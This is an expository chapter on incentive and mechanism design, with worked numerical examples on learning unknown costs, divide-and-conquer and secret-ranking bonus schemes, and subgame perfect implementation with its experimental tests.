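To choose a punishment, a price or a recommendation, the leader must know what the follower wants. Suppose a reply is worth 10 to the leader and costs 2 for one type of follower and 7 for another. The types are equally likely, and she cannot tell them apart. If she offers 2, only the first type accepts, and she earns 4 on average. If she offers 7, both accept, and she earns 3. She should therefore offer 2, even though half of the followers will refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that with many replies and types, finding the best offers is as hard as pricing many products for a customer with unknown tastes, which is NP-hard under standard assumptions.

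If the same players meet repeatedly, the leader can learn from the responses. Ratliff and colleagues proposed that the utility company try one reward scheme after another and estimate the household's preferences from how it responds. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, study a planner who pays many agents in this way. To get an agent to choose a target level, the planner pays a rate per unit equal to the agent's marginal cost at that level. For example, if the cost is *x*² and the target is 3, the marginal cost is 6, so a payment of 6 per unit leads the agent to choose 3.

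The planner doesn't know the costs, so it alternates between trying out rates to learn about them and using its best current estimate. After *t* rounds, the error in the estimates is of order 1/√*t*. The sum of the squared losses compared with a fully informed planner grows roughly as √*t* log *t*, so the average squared loss shrinks to zero. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) obtains a similar result when the agents' actions also affect the conditions they face later. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the agents' costs are curved enough for every payment rate to leave exactly one equilibrium, so they don't need to select among equilibria.

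Their agents respond to the current payment without considering what the planner will learn from their responses. Güçlü and colleagues consider a follower who takes into account what the leader will learn from his actions. Suppose only the follower knows the size of the shared job. If the leader's estimate is *z*, she announces *u* = 3*z*/8 − *v*/2. When the true size is 8, the follower would like her to believe it is about 21, because she would then announce *u* = 8 − *v*/2, and he could do nothing while she did the whole job. He can raise her estimate by working harder at first than he otherwise would.

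Güçlü and colleagues limit this manipulation with a budget *C*, which caps the expected total of his squared departures from his best immediate reply, up to a constant factor. Over *T* rounds, the leader's unavoidable loss is of order

max{ log *T*, min{ *C*, *T* } }.

The leader's loss per round soon becomes negligible if the follower cannot manipulate. If his manipulation budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, her total loss does too, however she learns. With one particular learning rule, though, a little manipulation can help her, because her estimates become more accurate if they are biased in one direction and he pushes them in the other.

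Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combine payments with recommendations. A mediator who does not know the players' payoffs learns about them from how the players respond to payments. The mediator then works out which correlated equilibrium is best for the mediator and pays the players to follow its recommendations. The players only have to learn well enough that, on average, no fixed strategy would have done noticeably better in the circumstances the mediator sets up, and they needn't foresee what the mediator will do.

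Over *T* rounds, the mediator can steer play towards its favourite among many equilibria at a rate of about *T*^(−1/4), while the average payment falls at a rate of about *T*^(−1/8). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. The mediator eventually pays almost nothing per round, but payments may remain substantial for a long time.

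## Payment schemes and mechanisms that leave one equilibrium

Carol cannot be sure of filling her Bach concert by promising Ann and Bob 0.5 each, because both may still go to Stravinsky. She can be sure if she publicly promises Ann 1.01 for coming. If Bob goes to Stravinsky, Ann gets 1.01 at Bach but only 1 by joining him, and if he goes to Bach, she already prefers Bach. She therefore comes whatever he does. Bob can work this out, so he comes too, although Carol has promised him nothing. Carol earns 2 and spends 1.01.

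In what economists call unique implementation, the leader sets a rule under which every equilibrium of the subgame gives the result she wants. She doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the followers will play, because her best and worst equilibrium payoffs are the same.

Carol can guarantee that both Ann and Bob come, without paying anything, if she can make Ann's payment depend on what Bob does. She can promise Ann 1.01 only if Ann comes and Bob doesn't. Ann then comes, Bob follows her, and Carol owes nothing. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, notes that such contracts easily solve most problems of this type, but that in many real settings a leader can only make a separate contract with each follower.

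### Two workers and a joint project

Suppose Ann and Bob work on a project for a firm that observes only whether the project succeeds. Each decides privately whether to make an effort, which costs 1. The project succeeds for certain if both make an effort, with probability 1/2 if only one does, and with probability 1/4 if neither does. Because the firm can't see who made an effort, it can only promise each of them a bonus for success. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) uses this kind of example, taken from a 2004 paper by Eyal Winter.

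With a bonus of 2 each, the payoffs are:

| | Bob works | Bob shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann works** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann shirks** | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

Both working is an equilibrium, and a slightly larger bonus makes each of them strictly prefer to work if the other does. But both shirking is also an equilibrium. If Bob shirks, Ann's effort raises the chance of success only from 1/4 to 1/2, so a bonus of 2 raises her expected pay by 1/2, which is less than her cost of effort.

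More generally, if Ann thinks Bob will work with probability *q*, her effort raises the chance of success by (1 + *q*)/4, so she needs a bonus of at least

*b*(*q*) = 4/(1 + *q*).

The payment Ann needs in order to work is 2 if she is sure that Bob will work and 4 if she is sure that he won't. To rule out joint shirking, the firm must give one of them a reason to work whatever the other does. It can promise Ann slightly more than 4 and Bob slightly more than 2. Ann then works in any case, and Bob works because he knows she will.

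The firm pays about 6 instead of 4 to be certain that neither worker shirks. It also pays the two workers very different amounts, although they are identical. If it offered equal public bonuses, it would have to pay more than 4 each, or more than 8 in total, because at anything less both might shirk.

### Divide and conquer

Carol and the firm both secure one follower first and rely on that follower to persuade the other. With more followers, the leader puts them in an order and pays each one just enough to join if everyone earlier in the order joins and everyone later stays out:

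payment to *i* = *u*ᵢ(stay out) − *u*ᵢ(join),

where both payoffs are calculated with the earlier followers in and the later ones out. A tiny addition to every payment breaks the ties. The first follower then joins whatever the others do, the second joins because the first will, and so on down the list.

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when a leader cannot choose the equilibrium, and when she has to offer everyone the same contract. Halac's 2024 lecture at Boston University, *Contracting for Coordination*, gives the main result for followers who each decide whether to join. If joining becomes more attractive as others join, every ranking of this kind leaves a single equilibrium, and no other scheme that does so costs less than the cheapest ranking.

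Making joint effort the only equilibrium can get much more expensive as the group grows. Suppose a project has five workers and each one who shirks halves the chance of success. A bonus of 2 each, or 10 in total, makes joint effort an equilibrium. To make it the only one with public bonuses, the firm has to promise the workers about 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, or about 62 in total.

None of this is necessary if joining becomes less attractive as others join, as it might when there is crowding. A follower then needs the largest payment when everyone else has joined, so a payment large enough to make joint participation an equilibrium is also large enough when fewer others join.

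If the followers differ, the order affects the cost. In an example from Halac's lecture, a firm needs to raise 3 units of capital from two investors, one with 1 unit and the other with 2, who could earn 10% safely elsewhere. The project's chance of success is proportional to the capital raised, and it pays a return only if it succeeds. If the larger investor comes first, it must be willing to invest alone, with a two-thirds chance of success, so it needs 15%. The smaller investor can then count on the larger one and accepts 10%, and the firm pays 0.4 in total. In the opposite order, the smaller investor needs 30% and the larger accepts 10%, for a total of 0.5, so the firm pays less when it gives the larger investor the higher rate.

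Chan gives a rule for networks. Suppose Ann's benefit from a network that Bob joins is *v*_A*θ*_B, where *v*_A measures how much she values company and *θ*_B how valuable his company is, and Bob's benefit from hers is *v*_B*θ*_A. Whoever comes first must be willing to join alone and so pays nothing. The other can be charged for the first one's company. The leader therefore collects *v*_B*θ*_A if Ann comes first and *v*_A*θ*_B if Bob does, so she should put Ann first if

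*v*_A/*θ*_A < *v*_B/*θ*_B.

The best terms go to people who get little from the network but whom others value. Chan proved that the same ratio determines the order in a large class of networks, and that the number of links a person has doesn't matter in itself.

Chan found that divide-and-conquer contracts can be optimal even for a leader who is much less pessimistic than one who pays for protection against every bad equilibrium. The result covers games in which a single function summarises everyone's incentives to switch, under two further conditions on how the followers' actions interact. In these games, the contracts are best for any leader whose expectations are at least as pessimistic as the prediction of a standard selection rule. With two players and two actions each, that rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in Aumann's game is the one where both play *d*.

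### Hiding who comes first

With public bonuses, Ann gets 4 because she can't rely on Bob, and Bob gets 2 because he can rely on her completely. Halac and colleagues showed that the firm can do better by keeping each worker unsure whether they are in Ann's position or Bob's. If each thought the other was at least 50% likely to work, each would need a bonus of only 4/1.5, or about 2.67. The firm would then pay both workers the same amount, for a total of 5.33 instead of 6.

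The firm saves money because the bonus a worker needs falls quickly at first as *q* rises from 0, and then more slowly. The bonus Ann needs falls by 1.33 when she goes from being certain that Bob will shirk to thinking he is equally likely to work or shirk. Bob starts out certain that Ann will work, and giving him the same even odds about her raises the bonus he needs by only 0.67.

The difficulty is to give both workers a reason for this confidence. The firm could toss a coin and offer Ann 4 or 2 accordingly, while Bob knows only that the two are equally likely. Bob then works for 2.67, because Ann is sure to work if she gets the 4, and Ann works for 2 because Bob does. The average total is 5.67. To get closer to 5.33, the firm gives the workers numbers:

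1. It secretly draws a number from 1 to 100.
2. It tosses a coin to decide which worker gets that number and which gets the next one up.
3. It tells each worker only their own number, and offers slightly more than 4 for number 1, slightly more than 2 for number 101, and slightly more than 2.67 for anything in between.

A worker with number 1 works in any case. A worker with number 2 knows that the other has number 1 or 3 with equal probability. Since number 1 works, the other worker has at least an even chance of working, so an offer of 2.67 is enough to make number 2 work. The same reasoning then applies to number 3, and so on up to 101. The two offers total 5.34 on average, and both workers nearly always get the same offer. With five identical workers, the method reduces the total from 62 to about 26.

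If the workers differ, the firm may prefer an open ranking. In the two-worker example, Halac and colleagues' formula implies that secrecy doesn't help when one worker's effort costs at least four times as much as the other's. The firm then ranks the lower-cost worker first.

The saving also depends on workers not comparing offers. If they can show each other their contracts before deciding whether to work, there is an equilibrium in which they all show them, since colleagues can assume the worst about anyone who refuses. The firm then does no better than with public bonuses. Halac and colleagues suggest this may help explain why many employers forbid staff to discuss pay.

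Private offers also create a commitment problem. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if followers see only their own offers and an unexpected offer does not change their beliefs about the others' offers. In the two-worker example, a firm that planned to offer Ann 4 could secretly offer her 2 instead. She would still work if she expected Bob to, and Bob would not notice. Bob anticipates this, so an offer he can't see gives him no reason to feel reassured. Halac and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the firm can commit to how it draws the offers.

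### Letting the workers reveal their plans

*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) proposes a scheme with equal public bonuses that costs almost nothing extra. Before the work starts, Ann publicly chooses between "collaborate" and "monopolize". With the numbers from the two-worker example, the firm could promise Ann and Bob 2.10 each if she collaborates, or 4.15 to Ann and nothing to Bob if she monopolizes.

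If Ann monopolizes, Bob shirks, but she can still work alone and get 4.15/2 − 1 = 1.075. If she collaborates and then shirks, she gets at most 1.05. She can get more than 1.075 only if she collaborates and works, which gives her 1.10 if Bob works too. So when Bob sees her collaborate, he should infer that she will work, and he should work too. She foresees this and collaborates. The firm pays 4.20 in total, and it could bring this as close to 4 as it likes by adjusting the two bonuses.

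This is forward induction, and Yuan acknowledges that a bad subgame perfect equilibrium remains, in which Ann monopolizes because she expects both of them to shirk if she collaborates. The scheme therefore leaves one outcome only if the players reason about why Ann chose not to monopolize. Ann also has to be very confident in Bob's reasoning, since with these bonuses collaborating is worthwhile only if she is about 98% sure that he will work. Second players in Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment responded to such signals far less reliably, although they were being asked to accept an unequal split and Bob is not.

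Another scheme uses the decision to participate as the signal. In *Pay to Quit*, Park and Sohn (2026) consider experts who each check one part of a project before its release. Only the expert knows whether the part needs repair, and the manager sees who participates but not who works. If participating earns a bonus, everyone participates, including those with nothing to fix. Park and Sohn's scheme instead pays a higher bonus to those who opt out if the project succeeds. Experts whose parts are sound then opt out, and so do any who would have left a fault unrepaired, because participating without working would pay them less.

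Anyone who still takes part must therefore be repairing something. Each expert can then expect more of the other parts to be sound, which makes their own repair more valuable and lowers the bonus they need. Park and Sohn proved that the scheme costs less than paying only for participation, whatever the experts believe about one another.

The leader may have no contract with some of the people whose behaviour matters. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) studies a worker whose future pay depends on how much effort the market expects. The employer spreads out the bonuses. Every bonus must be high enough to keep effort an equilibrium, and the spread must be wide enough to eliminate the equilibria in which the market expects too little effort. *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies a leader who can pay an agent but not an outsider who responds to that agent.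 She has to eliminate the agent's unwanted actions from the lowest upwards, allowing at each step for how the outsider would respond to the actions that remain.

### A buyer, a seller and a court that cannot see the value

So far the leader has known everyone's payoffs. Sometimes the players all know a fact that an outsider cannot check. For example, a buyer and a seller may both know the quality of a good, while the court that enforces their contract does not. A price that depends on quality then seems impossible to enforce.

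Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that a game with several stages can bring out such shared knowledge. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested an example in which the good is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the two want to trade at half its value. The contract sets these rules:

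1. The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. If the seller accepts the announcement, they trade at 35 after "high" or at 10 after "low". The seller can challenge it instead.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and gets a new offer, at 75 if the announcement was "high" and at 25 if it was "low". If the buyer takes the offer, the seller receives both the new price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 25, and a third party destroys the good.

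The new offer tests whether the buyer's announcement was true. Only a buyer who values the good at more than 25 wants it at that price, so a buyer who announces "low" and then takes the offer has lied. Backward induction starts with the buyer's choice of whether to take the offer.

| Value | Announcement | Buyer's reply to the new offer | Seller gets by challenging | Seller gets by accepting the announcement | Buyer ends up with |
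|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | High | Refuses | −25 | 35 | 35 |
| 70 | Low | Takes it | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | High | Refuses | −25 | 35 | −15 |
| 20 | Low | Refuses | −25 | 10 | 10 |

If a buyer falsely announces "low" when the good is worth 70 and the seller challenges, taking the offer gives the buyer 70 − 25 − 25 = 20 and refusing gives −25, so the buyer takes it. The seller foresees this and challenges, because challenging gives the seller 50 instead of 10. The buyer therefore gets 20 by lying, less than the 35 from telling the truth.

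Suppose the good is worth 20 and the buyer truthfully announces "low". If the seller challenged, the buyer would get 20 − 25 − 25 = −30 by taking the offer and −25 by refusing it. The buyer would refuse and the seller would lose 25, so the seller accepts the announcement. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the buyer always tells the truth, the seller never challenges it, and nobody pays a fine.

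The game has other Nash equilibria. In one, a buyer with a good worth 70 announces "low" and plans to refuse any new offer, so the seller doesn't challenge and the buyer gets 60. Subgame perfection rules this out because the buyer would give up 45 by refusing, so the threat is not credible, like Bob's threat to produce a lot in the sequential duopoly.

Moore and Repullo proved that mechanisms of this kind can implement almost any rule that bases outcomes on what the players know, if there is at least one private good, such as money. Three stages are enough, and under reasonable conditions the result holds even with two players.

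### What a slight doubt does

Aghion and others objected in 2012 that the result fails if the players are even slightly unsure of what it assumes they both know. The buyer and seller example shows why. Suppose the two values are initially equally likely, and each party gets a private signal of the value that is right 99% of the time. Could buyers always announce what their signals show, while sellers challenge only when their own signals contradict the announcement?

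Suppose they did. An honest buyer who announced "low" and was challenged would realise that the seller's signal was high. With one high signal and one low, the good is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20, which averages 45, so the buyer would take it at 25. But then even a seller whose own signal was low would want to challenge a buyer who announced "low", because she would get 50 instead of 10.

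If all sellers challenged, buyers would learn nothing from a challenge. An honest buyer would then expect the good to be worth only about 20.5 and would refuse it, so challenging would be unprofitable. If no seller challenged, buyers with high signals would lie. The intended behaviour is therefore not an equilibrium. More accurate signals don't help as long as they can be wrong, because two conflicting signals still cancel out.

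### How people play the mechanism

When Aghion and colleagues told both parties the good's exact value, the later stages worked much as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged over 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements. Buyers took the new offer more than 90% of the time after lying and always refused it after telling the truth. But buyers with a high-value good lied over 30% of the time.

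The main reason seems to be fear of an unjustified challenge. A truthful buyer gets 35 if the seller accepts the announcement, but −25 if the seller challenges it. A buyer who lies gets 20 even if the seller challenges. Lying is therefore better for anyone who thinks more than a quarter of truthful announcements will be challenged. Most buyers had this fear, although it was unfounded. Even most of those who told the truth had it, so much of the honesty in the experiment appears to have come from a dislike of lying. When the experimenters removed the seller's right to challenge an announcement of "high", lies became much rarer.

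When signals were right only 90% or 95% of the time, the share of buyers who announced "low" after a high signal rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall with experience. Buyers lied about as often when signals were right 99% of the time as when they were right 95% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, reports that sellers also began to challenge truthful "low" announcements because they believed buyers might take the new offer, which is the temptation that undermines the equilibrium in theory.

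Anger is a further obstacle, because a buyer caught lying may refuse the new offer to punish the seller. Aghion and colleagues chose payoffs that made refusing expensive for the buyer, who loses 45, but the seller loses 75. A seller who expects more than 53% of liars to refuse should therefore let a lie pass. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke retaliation against legitimate challenges. They added such motives to the theory and used it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

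Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, changed the order of moves so that the buyer and seller state the value at the same time, with a second stage if they disagree. This simultaneous report mechanism requires only initial rationalizability, which means players need not stay sure of one another's rationality after an unexpected move. It still works when there is a little doubt about the value. In their experiments, it produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when given the choice.
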